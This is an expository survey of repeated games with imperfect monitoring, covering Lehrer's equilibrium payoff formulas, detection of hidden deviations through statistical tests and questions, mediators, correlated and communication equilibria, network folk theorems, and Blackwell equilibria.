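At the other extreme, each player's actions are all in one class and monitoring is trivial. A profile then belongs to $C_i$ only if player $i$ is playing a best response, so the profiles in every $C_i$ are the stage game's Nash equilibria. Upper equilibria yield only averages of the payoffs from these stage-game equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, both formulas give (1, 1) as the only equilibrium payoff.

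In other games, players in closed rooms can do better under the lower limit than any stage-game equilibrium allows. Consider the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each either yields or dares:

| | Player 2: yield | Player 2: dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1: dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The stage game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other yields, and a third in which each yields with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3, or about 4.67. This is therefore the highest equal payoff the players can get from an upper equilibrium.

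Now let the players alternate between ever longer phases. In player 1's safe phases, player 1 dares against a yielding player 2 in a quarter of the stages. In the other three quarters, player 1 yields while player 2 yields with probability 2/3. Against this mixture player 1 earns 14/3 from either action, so player 1 is always playing a best response. Player 2 earns 19/3 in those stages. Both players average

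$$\tfrac14 \cdot 7 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{14}{3} \;=\; \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{19}{3} \;=\; 5.25 .$$

In the next phase they swap roles. Player 2 could cheat throughout player 1's safe phases, but by the end of the following phase the average is back near 5.25. The players receive no information about each other and make no threats. The improvement over 4.67 comes entirely from how the lower limit treats swings in the average.

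### When cheating costs information

Under semi-standard monitoring, a player's own action doesn't affect what they learn about the others. Under more general monitoring it can, so a player who cheats can end up learning less. For two players, Lehrer described this with two relations between actions.

Let $a$ and $b$ be actions of player 1. They are indistinguishable if player 2 gets the same signal from both, whatever player 2 does:

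$$Q_2(a, y) = Q_2(b, y) \quad \text{for every action } y \text{ of player 2.}$$

Action $b$ is more informative than $a$ if it separates every pair of opposing actions that $a$ separates:

$$Q_1(a, y) \ne Q_1(a, y') \;\Rightarrow\; Q_1(b, y) \ne Q_1(b, y') \quad \text{for all } y, y' .$$

"More informative" includes ties, so two actions can each be more informative than the other. In the earlier auction, a bid of 2 is more informative than a bid of 3. After bidding 3, Anna learns only how many of her rivals also bid 3, which she would also learn by bidding 2. But her rivals may see a different announcement, so the two bids are distinguishable.

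We write $b \succeq a$ if both relations hold. When player 1 plays $b$ instead of $a$, player 2's signal stays the same, and player 1 can work out the signal that $a$ would have produced. Player 1 can then behave exactly as if they had played $a$, so player 2 cannot detect the deviation through any signal or question, then or later.

The sets $C_1$ and $C_2$ must therefore rule out gains from precisely these deviations. For two players with general signals,

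$$C_1 = \{(x_1, x_2) : u_1(a, x_2) \ge u_1(b, x_2) \text{ whenever } x_1(a) > 0 \text{ and } b \succeq a\},$$

and $C_2$ is defined in the same way for player 2. From a pair in $C_1$, player 1 can gain only through a deviation that could change player 2's signals or that costs player 1 information.

Renault and Tomala give an example in which a player has to cooperate to stay informed. The stage game is a prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 never sees anything and so cannot tell whether player 2 cooperated or defected. Player 2 sees what player 1 did only after cooperating. Defecting is therefore less informative for player 2 than cooperating, so mutual cooperation belongs to $C_2$. It also belongs to $C_1$, because a cooperating player 2 notices at once if player 1 defects.

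Player 2's defections can be detected by asking about the information they lose when they defect. Suppose a trusted mediator privately tells player 1 what to do. At stage $t$ the mediator recommends defection with probability $1/\sqrt t$ and cooperation otherwise, then asks player 2 what player 1 did. The mediator recommends only about 200 defections over the first 10,000 stages. Whenever player 2 defects in these stages, they have to guess the answer, and they are wrong with probability at least 1 in 100. If player 2 defects 1,000 times, the chance that they answer correctly every time is therefore less than 1 in 20,000. After one wrong answer, the mediator recommends mutual defection forever.

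### Asking questions without a mediator

Renault and Tomala note that without the mediator, the only uniform equilibrium payoff in this example is (1, 1). Player 2 still loses information by defecting, but player 1 can't receive an answer from player 2 and so can't test for this loss. Lehrer's theorems for two players therefore assume non-trivial information, meaning that each player has at least one action that gives them some information about what the other did. The players can then communicate through their actions.

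A small change to the example shows how. Player 2 gets a third action, ringing a bell, which player 1 can hear. Player 1 still cannot tell whether player 2 cooperates or defects. The players agree to cooperate, except that player 1 occasionally defects at random. After every 1,000 stages, player 1 picks one of them and spells out its number in binary over the next ten stages, cooperating for 0 and defecting for 1. Player 2 answers in the following stage by ringing the bell if player 1 defected at the chosen stage.

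Player 2 knows the answer unless they defected at the stage player 1 chose, in which case they have to guess. They do not know in advance which stage that will be, so every defection risks a wrong answer. Player 1 cannot pass off extra defections as random ones, because player 2 can count player 1's defections and compare the total with the agreed rate.

The questions take up about 1% of the time here. If the periods grow longer, this share falls towards 0, since identifying one stage among a million takes only 20 binary digits. The frequency of random defections can also fall towards 0. Suppose player 1 defects with probability $1/k$ in period $k$, while player 2 defects at a fixed share $f$ of all stages. From the second period on, player 2 fails each question with probability at least $f/k$. The sum of these probabilities diverges, so player 2 almost surely gives a wrong answer at some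 point. In the long run, neither the questions nor the random defections affect the players' averages.

### The 1989 theorem

In *Lower equilibrium payoffs in two-player repeated games with non-observable actions* (1989), Lehrer found all the lower equilibrium payoffs of two-player games with non-trivial information:

$$E_{\text{lower}} = \operatorname{conv} u(C_1) \cap \operatorname{conv} u(C_2) \cap IR .$$

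The payoffs must be individually rational, an average over pairs in $C_1$, and an average, possibly a different one, over pairs in $C_2$.

The equilibrium strategies again alternate between ever longer phases. During a phase based on $C_1$, player 1 can follow a fixed list of actions that player 2 also knows. This is enough because the condition for $C_1$ applies to each of player 1's actions separately, so a pair in which player 1 randomises is an average of pairs in which player 1 does not.

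Player 2 may have to randomise in this phase, and the randomness helps to detect deviations. Player 2 occasionally tries every available action. If player 1 replaces an action on the list with one that player 2 can distinguish from it, player 2 eventually uses an action that distinguishes the two and sees a signal that the list rules out. If player 1 switches to an indistinguishable but less informative action, questions about player 2's random choices reveal the switch. By the definition of $C_1$, no other deviation makes player 1 better off during the phase. The players exchange roles in the next phase.

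Player 2's unseen gains in the phases based on $C_1$ do not matter because, as before, the next phase is so much longer that it brings player 2's average back down.

### When players see their own payoffs

The gap between the lower and upper limits disappears in an important class of games. In 1992 Lehrer, in *Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions and Observable Payoffs*, studied two players who learn at least their own payoff after every stage. In these games the lower, upper, uniform and Banach criteria all give the same equilibrium payoffs:

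$$E = \operatorname{conv} u(C_1 \cap C_2) \cap IR .$$

Under this assumption, player 2 sees their own payoff, so if they still can't tell $a$ from $b$, both actions must give them the same payoff, whatever they play. Player 1's unseen deviations therefore never hurt or help player 2. In the game with the hidden primes, they can. When player 2 plays L, they get 4 if player 1 plays A and 1 if player 1 plays A′, but they see the same letter in both cases.

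The two formulas now agree, by a short geometric argument. Let $w = (w_1, w_2)$ be an individually rational payoff pair that is an average over $C_1$ and also an average over $C_2$.

In each pair in the average over $C_2$, we can replace every action that player 1 uses with the best action that is indistinguishable from it and more informative. This cannot lower player 1's payoff. Player 2's payoff from each of their possible actions stays the same, so player 2 still cannot gain from an undetectable deviation, and now player 1 cannot either. This gives an average over $C_1 \cap C_2$ with exactly $w_2$ for player 2 and at least $w_1$ for player 1. Replacing player 2's actions in the same way in the average over $C_1$ gives another average over $C_1 \cap C_2$, with exactly $w_1$ for player 1 and at least $w_2$ for player 2.

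A third point comes from mutual punishment. Let each player use the mixed action that holds the other to their minmax level, with both actions then improved in the same way. The replacements don't change the other player's payoffs, so each punishment still works. The resulting pair belongs to $C_1 \cap C_2$ and gives neither player more than their minmax level, so its payoffs are at most $w_1$ and $w_2$. The three points form a triangle that contains $w$, because one lies level with $w$ or to its right, one directly above it, and one below and to its left. Hence $w$ is an average over $C_1 \cap C_2$.

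It also follows that players who see their own payoffs can sustain every efficient, individually rational outcome. An outcome is efficient if no feasible alternative gives one player more without giving the other less. A profitable deviation by player 1 that player 2 could not detect would leave player 2's payoff unchanged, so the original profile could not have been efficient.

### Tests, punishments and a fresh start

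It remains to show that players can enforce an agreement that requires both of them to randomise. Any action with positive probability is legitimate, so they have to count signals rather than check single actions. In Sorin's sketch of the proof for semi-standard monitoring, the players test these counts at the end of each block and punish during the next block if they find a deviation. The version below uses longer punishments and specific numbers to show how the errors shrink.

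Suppose player 1 has two classes of actions and is supposed to choose the first with probability $p$. Over a block of $n$ stages, let $N$ be the number of times player 2 sees that class. If player 1 is honest, Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{N}{n} - p\right| \ge \eta\right) \;\le\; \frac{p(1-p)}{n\eta^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4n\eta^2} .$$

With 10,000 stages and a margin $\eta$ of 0.1, an honest player fails with probability at most 1/400.

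The test also limits what a dishonest player can gain while still passing it. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the highest expected payoffs player 1 can get from the two classes against player 2's agreed mixture. By the definition of $C_1$, the agreement already lets player 1 use the best action in each class. Player 1 can therefore gain only by using the better class too often, which adds at most $\eta\,|m_1 - m_2|$ per stage if player 1 passes the test. If the target payoffs are an average over several profiles, the players play each profile for its share of the block and test each part separately.

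The players now combine ten blocks into a super block. As soon as somebody fails a test, the other player punishes them for the rest of the super block. Then both players forget everything and begin the next super block afresh. Let $M$ be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the table. A player who deviates openly can gain at most $M$ per stage for one block before the punishment starts, which adds at most $M/10$ to the agreed average over the super block. The small gains from blocks they passed add at most another $M/10$. With two players and ten blocks, honest players trigger a false alarm in at most 5% of super blocks.

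Longer super blocks reduce all these errors together. With 100 blocks of 100 million stages each and a margin of 0.01, a deviation gains at most $0.02M$, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.5%.

Because of the fresh start, a false alarm harms the players for at most one super block, whereas punishment is permanent in the strategies of Capitaine and colleagues. The date of the fresh start is also fixed in advance, so players with private signals can return to the agreement without first agreeing on whether anybody broke it.

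For games with observable payoffs, Lehrer combined the counts with the questions described earlier. In Sorin's outline of the proof, one player follows a fixed sequence of actions, which the other can check directly and through questions. The other player randomises and faces a statistical test.

### From finite games to uniform equilibria

Each super block is an approximate equilibrium of a finite game. A general result, which Renault and Tomala take from Jean-François Mertens, Sorin and Shmuel Zamir, turns a sequence of such equilibria into a uniform equilibrium. Payoffs $w$ are uniform equilibrium payoffs exactly when there are errors $\varepsilon_k$ decreasing to 0 such that, for each $k$ and some $T_k$, the $T_k$-stage game has an $\varepsilon_k$-equilibrium with payoffs within $\varepsilon_k$ of $w$. In an $\varepsilon_k$-equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff by more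 than $\varepsilon_k$.

To build the infinite game, the players repeat the first finite equilibrium $l_1$ times, then the second one $l_2$ times, and so on, forgetting the past at each new start. They choose the numbers of repetitions so that

$$l_k T_k \varepsilon_k \ge T_{k+1} .$$

The players move on to longer games only after playing for so long that one run of the new length is short by comparison, so a deviator cannot raise the average noticeably in the middle of a run. In the example above, the short super block lasts 100,000 stages and the long one 10 billion. If $\varepsilon_1 = 0.2$, the players have to repeat the short one 500,000 times before moving on.

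In the strategies for lower equilibria, each phase must be so long that all earlier play becomes negligible. A uniform equilibrium needs the opposite pattern of growth, in which each new run is negligibly short compared with the play before it.

The result implies that any equilibrium payoff of a finitely repeated game is also a uniform equilibrium payoff, because the players can repeat the finite equilibrium forever. Renault and Tomala could not say whether the same is true of every discounted equilibrium payoff.

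For the reverse direction, Contou-Carrère and Tomala studied finite games with semi-standard monitoring and no randomisation. They assumed that, for each player, some equilibrium of the stage game gives that player more than the minmax level. Under this assumption, as the game gets longer, the set of equilibrium payoffs converges to the set that Lehrer found for the infinite game.

They also found that credible threats can be weaker when actions are hidden. In the game with the primes, player 1 can hold player 2 to a payoff of 1 only by playing B′. But whatever player 2 does in response, at least one player can then gain from a deviation that goes unseen, so no perfect equilibrium of a finite or discounted game can include this punishment. The harshest actions that player 1 can credibly use hold player 2 to a payoff of 2. This problem does not arise if players care only about long-run averages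 and each punishment ends after finitely many stages.

### Shared secrets and correlated equilibria

When signals are private, the players come to know different things about the past, and this knowledge can correlate their future actions. Their play in the rest of the game is then a correlated equilibrium rather than an ordinary one. In a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Aumann, each player receives a private message before play, and the messages may depend on one another.

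Renault and Tomala give a two-stage example in which two players each have three actions. Each action has exactly one opposing action that gives both players 0. Every other pair gives one player 2 and the other 1. After the first stage, both players learn only whether they got 0. The stage game has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and earn 1 on average.

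In the repeated game, both players randomise in this way at the first stage. If they get 0, they randomise again at the second stage; otherwise, they repeat their actions. When they repeat, each player knows that the other is using one of two equally likely actions, and the best response is to keep the same action, which gives 3/2 on average. The first-stage actions thus serve as a correlation device, and the players average 7/6 over the two stages, although no equilibrium of the stage game gives more than 1.

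In *Correlated equilibria in two-player repeated games with nonobservable actions* (1992), Lehrer added such a device from the start, and the analysis became easier. Let $p(a, y)$ be the probability that the device recommends $a$ to player 1 and $y$ to player 2. The distribution $p$ belongs to the set $P_1$ if player 1 cannot gain from an unseen deviation after any recommendation:

$$\sum_y p(a, y)\, u_1(a, y) \;\ge\; \sum_y p(a, y)\, u_1(b, y) \quad \text{whenever } b \succeq a .$$

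The set $P_2$ is the same for player 2. With non-trivial information, the upper, uniform and Banach criteria all give the correlated equilibrium payoffs

$$u(P_1 \cap P_2) \cap IR ,$$

while the lower criterion gives $u(P_1) \cap u(P_2) \cap IR$, which in general is larger. It makes no difference whether the device sends messages only before the first stage or at every stage.

The proof uses the device to monitor the players. The device gives every action a small probability that shrinks over time, and occasionally it secretly tells one player what it recommended to the other. Distinguishable deviations eventually produce a signal that contradicts what that player was told. To catch players who give up information, the device picks a past stage at random, and both players report in code the signals they received then. Players who deviate at a lasting share of the stages will eventually have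 to report on a stage for which they lack the necessary information. Lehrer could also do without the later messages by having the players generate the random dates through their own moves.

Under the lower limit, the players can achieve the same payoffs with or without a device. For any distribution in $P_1$, when player 1 receives the recommendation $a$, player 2's action follows some conditional distribution, and $a$ paired with that distribution is in $C_1$. The whole distribution is an average of such pairs, so $u(P_1) = \operatorname{conv} u(C_1)$.

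Under the upper limit, correlation can help even without any signals, as the game of chicken in closed rooms shows. Half the time, the device recommends yielding to both players. A quarter of the time it tells the first player to dare and the second to yield, and a quarter of the time it does the reverse. A player who hears "yield" knows that the other will yield with probability 2/3, so yielding and daring both pay 14/3. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, and prefers to dare. Each player earns 5.25 on average. Achieving this payoff earlier required ever longer phases and the lower limit, but here no deviation is profitable over any horizon.

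For ordinary equilibria judged by the upper limit or the uniform criterion, Lehrer's formulas cover semi-standard monitoring and two-player games with observable payoffs. In other two-player games with non-trivial information, the correlated payoffs give an upper bound. It is hard to determine how much of this correlation the players can create themselves through their private histories. In 2011, Renault and Tomala still described finding a general formula as an open problem, even for two players.

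## From 1990: more players, random signals and communication

Lehrer's relations between actions identify the deviations that a second player can never detect, provided the same actions always produce the same signals. When signals are random, a player can also hide a deviation by mixing several actions.

### Imitating an action by mixing others

Suppose player 1 has agreed to play $a$, which gives player 2 a good signal with probability 0.5. Two other actions, $b$ and $c$, give a good signal with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Player 2 would soon notice if player 1 switched permanently to either one. But if player 1 tosses a fair coin between $b$ and $c$ at every stage, each signal is good with probability 0.5, just as with $a$. If player 1's payoffs are 1 from $a$, 3 from $b$ and 0 from $c$, player 1 earns an average of 1.5 instead of 1, and player 2 cannot detect the change from the signals.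 With deterministic signals, player 1 cannot hide detectable actions by mixing them, because a mixture produces the same signals as $a$ only if every action in it does.

In *Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, Hillas and Liu (1995) therefore redefined Lehrer's two relations for mixed actions. Two mixed actions of player 1 are indistinguishable if they give player 2's signals the same probabilities, whatever player 2 does.

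They defined "more informative" by adapting David Blackwell's way of comparing experiments. A mixed action $x$ is more informative than $y$ if a player who has used $x$ can use a lottery to turn the resulting signal into one that looks as if it came from $y$. Suppose the signal from $y$ identifies player 2's action correctly 80% of the time and the signal from $x$ does so 90% of the time. After playing $x$, player 1 can reverse the signal with probability 1/8, which makes it correct with probability $0.9 \cdot \tfrac78 + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac18 = 0.8$. No lottery can turn the 80% signal into a 90% one, so $y$ is not more informative than $x$.

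The invented signal must also fit what player 2 saw. Let $\theta(s_1, s_2 \mid x, z)$ be the probability of the signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ when player 1 uses $x$ and player 2 uses $z$. If $x$ and $y$ are indistinguishable, $x$ is more informative when there are lotteries $L$ such that

$$\theta(s_1, s_2 \mid y, z) = \sum_{s_1'} \theta(s_1', s_2 \mid x, z)\, L(s_1 \mid s_1') \quad \text{for all } z, s_1, s_2 .$$

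If the weather affects both players' signals, for example, player 2 can ask about particular days. If player 1 makes up the answers, he will name the wrong days even if he gets the overall frequency of rain right. This problem does not arise with deterministic signals, because the actions alone determine what player 2 saw.

Hillas and Liu proved that, with these definitions, Lehrer's formula for correlated equilibrium payoffs carries over for two players who can each learn something about the other's actions. The only change is that the unseen deviations now include mixed actions.

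### Two suspects

With three or more players, everybody may know that somebody has cheated without knowing who. Renault and Tomala give an example that can be told as a story about two employees and a manager. While the manager carries on as usual, the employees' payoffs are:

| | Player 2: comply | Player 2: cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: comply** | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: cheat** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

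The manager can instead favour one employee, who then gets 2 while the other gets 0, whatever the employees do. The manager always earns 0. The employees see each other's actions, but the manager sees nothing and depends on their reports.

The manager can hold either employee to 0, so every feasible payoff pair is individually rational. These pairs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). If the manager saw everything, the players could sustain every pair in this triangle.

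Now suppose each employee keeps accusing the other. Player 1 may be cheating and lying about player 2, or the other way round, and the manager hears the same reports in both cases. Suppose the manager carries on for a share $w$ of the time, favours player 1 for a share $e$ and player 2 for a share $m$. The cheat's average payoff is then at least $w + 2e$ if it is player 1 and at least $w + 2m$ if it is player 2. Since $w + e + m = 1$, these amounts add up to 2, so if the agreed payoffs add up to less than 2, at least one employee gains by cheating.

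The players can sustain all the other pairs. To sustain payoffs of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the manager responds to conflicting reports by favouring player 2 three quarters of the time. A guilty player 1 then gets 0.5 and a guilty player 2 gets 1.5, so neither gains by deviating.

Under the lower limit, there is no such restriction. As in Lehrer's lower equilibria, the manager can alternate between favouring player 2 and favouring player 1, in blocks that are each much longer than the last, so that each suspect's average keeps returning close to 0.

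### Coordinating in secret

Private signals can also make punishments harsher. In another of Renault and Tomala's examples, player 3 chooses W or E while players 1 and 2 each choose A or B. Player 3 loses 1 by choosing W when the others both choose A, or E when they both choose B, and otherwise loses nothing. Players 1 and 2 see all actions, but player 3 sees only player 2's.

If players 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, player 3 loses 1/4 per stage on average. If they could always match, with A and B equally likely, player 3 would lose 1/2. They can do this at every other stage. At odd stages they toss separate coins, and at even stages both repeat player 1's previous action, which player 3 did not see. Player 3's average loss is then 3/8.

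Olivier Gossner and Tomala found the exact limit in 2007. Suppose players 1 and 2 share a secret random bit at each stage that names an action, and each of them independently departs from it with probability $x$. Player 3's expected loss is

$$\frac{(1-x)^2 + x^2}{2},$$

which is largest when they never depart. But the departures supply the randomness for future secrets. The two players together create $2H(x)$ bits per stage, where $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ measures the uncertainty of one player's departure. Player 3 learns one bit per stage, because player 2's action looks like a fair coin toss. The supply of secrets lasts only if $2H(x) \ge 1$, so $x$ must be at least about 0.11. The loss is then about 0.40, and player 3's minmax level falls from −0.25 to about −0.40.

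Gossner and Tomala's method requires the punishing players to share the same information, which must include everything the victim knows. It also requires that the victim's action not affect the victim's signal. In 2011 nobody had a general formula without these assumptions.

### What a mediator can achieve

A trusted mediator removes some of these difficulties. Before each stage the mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and afterwards each player privately reports a signal to the mediator. Players can ignore the recommendations and lie in their reports, and the arrangement is a communication equilibrium if no player gains by doing so.

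Renault and Tomala (2004), in *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, found all the communication equilibrium payoffs under the uniform criterion, for any number of players and any signals. Each payoff combination must come from a distribution over action profiles in which no player has a profitable deviation that leaves the probabilities of all reports unchanged. It must also be jointly rational, a condition that extends individual rationality to groups of suspects.

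A deviation $\delta_i$ specifies what player $i$ does after each recommendation and what they report after each signal. The deviations of several players are similar if the mediator receives reports with the same probabilities whichever of them deviates. Give each player a weight $q_i \ge 0$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $SD(q)$ be the lists of similar deviations for the players with positive weight. Payoffs $x$ are jointly rational if, for every choice of weights,

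$$\sum_i q_i x_i \;\ge\; \max_{\delta \in SD(q)} \; \min_{a} \; \sum_i q_i\, u_i(a; \delta_i),$$

where $u_i(a; \delta_i)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff when the mediator recommends the profile $a$ and only $i$ deviates. In the manager's game, equal weights on the two employees give a right-hand side of 1, so their payoffs must add up to at least 2.

If all the weight is on one player, the condition requires that this player get at least the payoff to which the others could hold them with coordinated lotteries. With two players it requires nothing further, because each can hold the other to their minmax level at the same time. Under perfect monitoring with three or more players, the majority of reports are honest and identify who deviated.

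The proof turns the problem into a game between the mediator and a single cheater. Chance picks the cheater's identity at the start, and only the cheater learns it. Aumann and Maschler studied games of this kind, which here has one payoff table for each possible cheater. A theorem by Elon Kohlberg (1975) shows that the uninformed side can keep the informed side's average payoff below a given target in every table at once exactly when the inequality above holds. To expose detectable deviations, the mediator recommends each profile occasionally, as the device does in Lehrer's correlated equilibria. If signals are random, the mediator tests their frequencies over long blocks.

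Kohlberg's strategy adapts to what has happened so far. In one of Renault and Tomala's games, the mediator suspects players 1 and 2 and asks each of them for a fixed action. Player 3 chooses W or E, and sees only whether both suspects complied. A guilty player 1 earns 1 by complying when player 3 chooses E, and a guilty player 2 earns 1 by disobeying when player 3 chooses W. Otherwise, the guilty player earns 0. If player 3 tosses a fair coin at every stage, whichever suspect is guilty can average 1/2.

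To hold both to 1/4, the mediator can calculate after each stage what each suspect would have averaged if guilty and how far this exceeds 1/4. The mediator then recommends W with a probability $p$ equal to player 1's share of the total excess. If both suspects comply, player 1's possible gain is $1-p$, with weight $p$. If either disobeys, player 2's possible gain is $p$, with weight $1-p$. The weighted gain is $p(1-p)$ in both cases, which is never more than 1/4. Blackwell's approachability theorem, on which Kohlberg built, then implies that neither average stays above 1/4 by any fixed amount.

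The equilibrium payoffs in this game are the feasible ones with $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} \ge 1$. This set has a curved edge, whereas the equilibrium payoff set of a two-player game with deterministic signals always has straight edges.

The theorem also limits what players can achieve without a mediator. Renault and Tomala later showed that the set contains every equilibrium payoff of the finite game, the discounted game for any discount factor, and the infinite game under the uniform criterion.

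### Lines and rings

In a network where players see only their neighbours, a cheater may have too few witnesses. Suppose the manager's game is played on a line, with player 2 between player 1 and the manager. The manager now sees player 2 but learns about player 1 only from player 2. If the manager responds to an accusation by favouring player 2, player 2 can earn 2 by making a false one. If the manager ignores accusations, player 1 can cheat and earn 3. The employees' payoffs must again add up to at least 2, even with a mediator.

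On a ring of four players, by contrast, each player has two neighbours who can act as witnesses. If player 1 cheats, players 2 and 4 both see it and can tell player 3. Suppose player 3 punishes player 1 only when both neighbours accuse player 1. Then one neighbour lying alone cannot trigger the punishment, and if player 1 is the only one to deviate, both neighbours will report it. This is enough for Nash equilibrium, which only has to deter deviations by one player at a time.

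The ring works because removing any one player leaves the others connected, whereas removing the middle player from the line disconnects the rest. Neighbours must also see each other. If three players sit in a ring and each sees only the player on their left, each player has only one witness, and the manager's game has the same restriction as on the line. In 1998, Renault and Tomala showed that well-connected networks of this kind support all feasible and individually rational payoffs, and that two separate paths between any two players are necessary.

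Benso proves a version for discounted payoffs with stricter credibility requirements. After player 1 cheats, player 4 may prefer to hide it, so the players need a way to report cheating to everyone even if somebody lies at every stage. They can send free messages, but only to their neighbours. If the network stays connected after any one player is removed, and the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above their minmax levels. If removing some player disconnects the network, the folk theorem fails for some payoff functions, but not necessarily all.

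In Benso's protocol every message carries a fresh random number. Suppose player 2 sends players 1 and 3 a message with the number 0.37, falsely saying that player 1 cheated. Player 1 knows the accusation is false and sends an alarm with the same number to player 4, who passes it on to player 3. Player 3 sees that the numbers match and rejects the accusation. If the longest cycle in the network has $c$ players, everybody learns of a real deviation within $1 + (c-3)(2c-3)$ stages, which is 6 stages for a ring of four and 120 for a ring of ten. The punishments and rewards that follow are modelled on Fudenberg and Maskin's.

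When players can make public announcements, they do not need the network to pass on information. Elchanan Ben-Porath and Michael Kahneman showed in 1996 that it is then enough for two others to observe each player. In *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2002), they let players pay to observe each other and need only one monitor at a time. The monitor checks the monitored player at one secretly chosen stage in a long period. The monitored player departs from the agreed actions at a secretly chosen stage to test whether the monitor is watching. At the end of the period, both announce what they did and saw. If their announcements conflict, the other players punish both and assign new monitors, so the same pair cannot conflict twice in a row. As players become more patient, the periods can grow longer and the average cost of monitoring tends to zero.

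### Private signals without announcements

Without announcements, players with private signals have no common record on which to base a punishment. A player who sees a bad signal does not know whether the others saw one too, or whether they expect a punishment to begin.

In 2006, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved a folk theorem for this case with discounted payoffs, any number of players and signals that are almost always correct. Their strategies divide the game into blocks. At the start of each block, every player is indifferent between a strategy that rewards another player and one that punishes that player, so beliefs about the others' signals do not matter.

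*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) drops the requirement of near-perfect signals for two players. The folk theorem holds for almost all such games if each player has enough possible signals, without messages or a public lottery. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) allows free messages and uses a stage-game equilibrium as the threat. It assumes that the signal probabilities from a player's different actions are linearly independent, which rules out the imitation by mixing described above.

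These theorems hold the quality of the signals fixed and assume the players are as patient as necessary. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let both vary. Their bound on how strong the players' incentives can be depends on the discount factor, the precision of the signals and the variance of payoffs in equilibrium. Greater patience may therefore fail to support cooperation if the signals become less precise at the same time.

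### One strategy for all patient players

Many discounted equilibria work only for one exact discount factor. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study strategies that remain in equilibrium for every discount factor above some threshold. They named the concept after Blackwell, who had used this criterion for decisions by a single person.

The requirement mainly restricts randomisation. A player mixes two actions only if both give the same total payoff. Let $d_k$ be the difference between the expected payoffs that the two actions lead to $k$ stages later. The player is indifferent if

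$$d_0 + d_1\delta + d_2\delta^2 + \dots = 0 .$$

If a player is indifferent between two actions for every discount factor $\delta$ in an interval, the actions must give the same expected payoff today and at every later stage. This is because the difference between their expected discounted payoffs is a power series in $\delta$, and a power series that equals zero throughout an interval has only zero coefficients. Indifference at a single $\delta$ is not enough, since a gain tomorrow can then balance a loss today.

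Under perfect monitoring this only weakens some punishments. In one of Cavounidis and colleagues' games, player 2 could hold player 1 to 1/2 by mixing two actions equally, but one of those actions always gives player 2 a higher payoff. The harshest mixture that leaves player 2 indifferent at the current stage holds player 1 to 3/4. With minmax levels adjusted in this way, a folk theorem still holds if the set of remaining payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

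Imperfect public signals restrict the players further. Actions affect the probabilities of the signals, and later play must depend on the signals to give players a reason to forgo short-term gains. In almost all games without a public lottery, the players can therefore use only pure action profiles or equilibria of the stage game.

The loss is small in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, where a public signal is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. Patient players who know the discount factor can get about 1.04 each by mixing, but at most 1 each without mixing. Occasional defection helps because a player's defection is much easier to detect when the other defects too.

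With private signals, cooperation can be impossible in a Blackwell equilibrium. Suppose that, given the actions, one player's signal carries no information about the other's. If nobody randomises, a player's signals never help predict whether the other will punish or cooperate next. A player responds to such signals only if indifferent between the possible responses, which happens only for particular discount factors. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, players in a Blackwell equilibrium therefore repeat the stage-game equilibrium forever.

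Renault and Tomala show that every uniform equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium for all discount factors close enough to 1. Therefore, strategies that do not depend on the exact discount factor can support all uniform equilibrium payoffs, as long as players ignore very small gains.

### Open cases without a mediator

Without a mediator, the set of equilibrium payoffs can be much smaller than Renault and Tomala's upper bound, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma where player 2 must cooperate to stay informed.

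That game has been solved, but in 2011 nobody had a general formula for two-player games in which one player sees nothing. For three or more players, the uniform equilibrium payoffs were known for every payoff function under only one non-trivial kind of signal, semi-standard monitoring. Renault and Tomala also left open, even when a mediator is allowed, the question of which signals let three or more players sustain every feasible and individually rational payoff.

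## From 1993: what a player can learn about the others' strategies

In the equilibria described so far, players know one another's strategies and only need to notice departures from them. A player who starts without this knowledge might try to infer three things from past play: what the others have done, what they will do next, and what they would do in situations that never arise. Imperfect signals make even the others' past actions hard to infer. But a player who sees every action and correctly predicts every later one may still never learn the others' full strategies, which include how they would act in those situations that never arise.

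Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma have cooperated at every stage. Player 2 may be following grim trigger or may be cooperating unconditionally. The two strategies produce the same play until player 1 defects. A strategy prescribes an action after every history, and there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, histories of length ten, but the players see what it prescribes after only one of them. Player 1's best choice depends on what player 2 would do after the others. Defecting forever earns 5 a stage against the unconditional cooperator, but 5 once and then 1 a stage against grim trigger.

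Suppose player 1 initially assigns probability 1/3 to each of these strategies and 1/3 to a player who tosses a fair coin at every stage. After ten stages of mutual cooperation, the probability of the coin-tosser falls to 1 in 2,049 by Bayes' rule. The other two strategies remain equally likely, however long mutual cooperation continues. Player 1 can predict cooperation almost with certainty, but has learned nothing about whether a defection would be punished.

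### Learning to predict the play

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) worked out where such learning leads in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Their players know their own payoffs, see all actions and discount the future. Each player starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the others' strategies, then chooses a best response to it and updates it by Bayes' rule. The players' beliefs may differ and may be wrong about a great deal.

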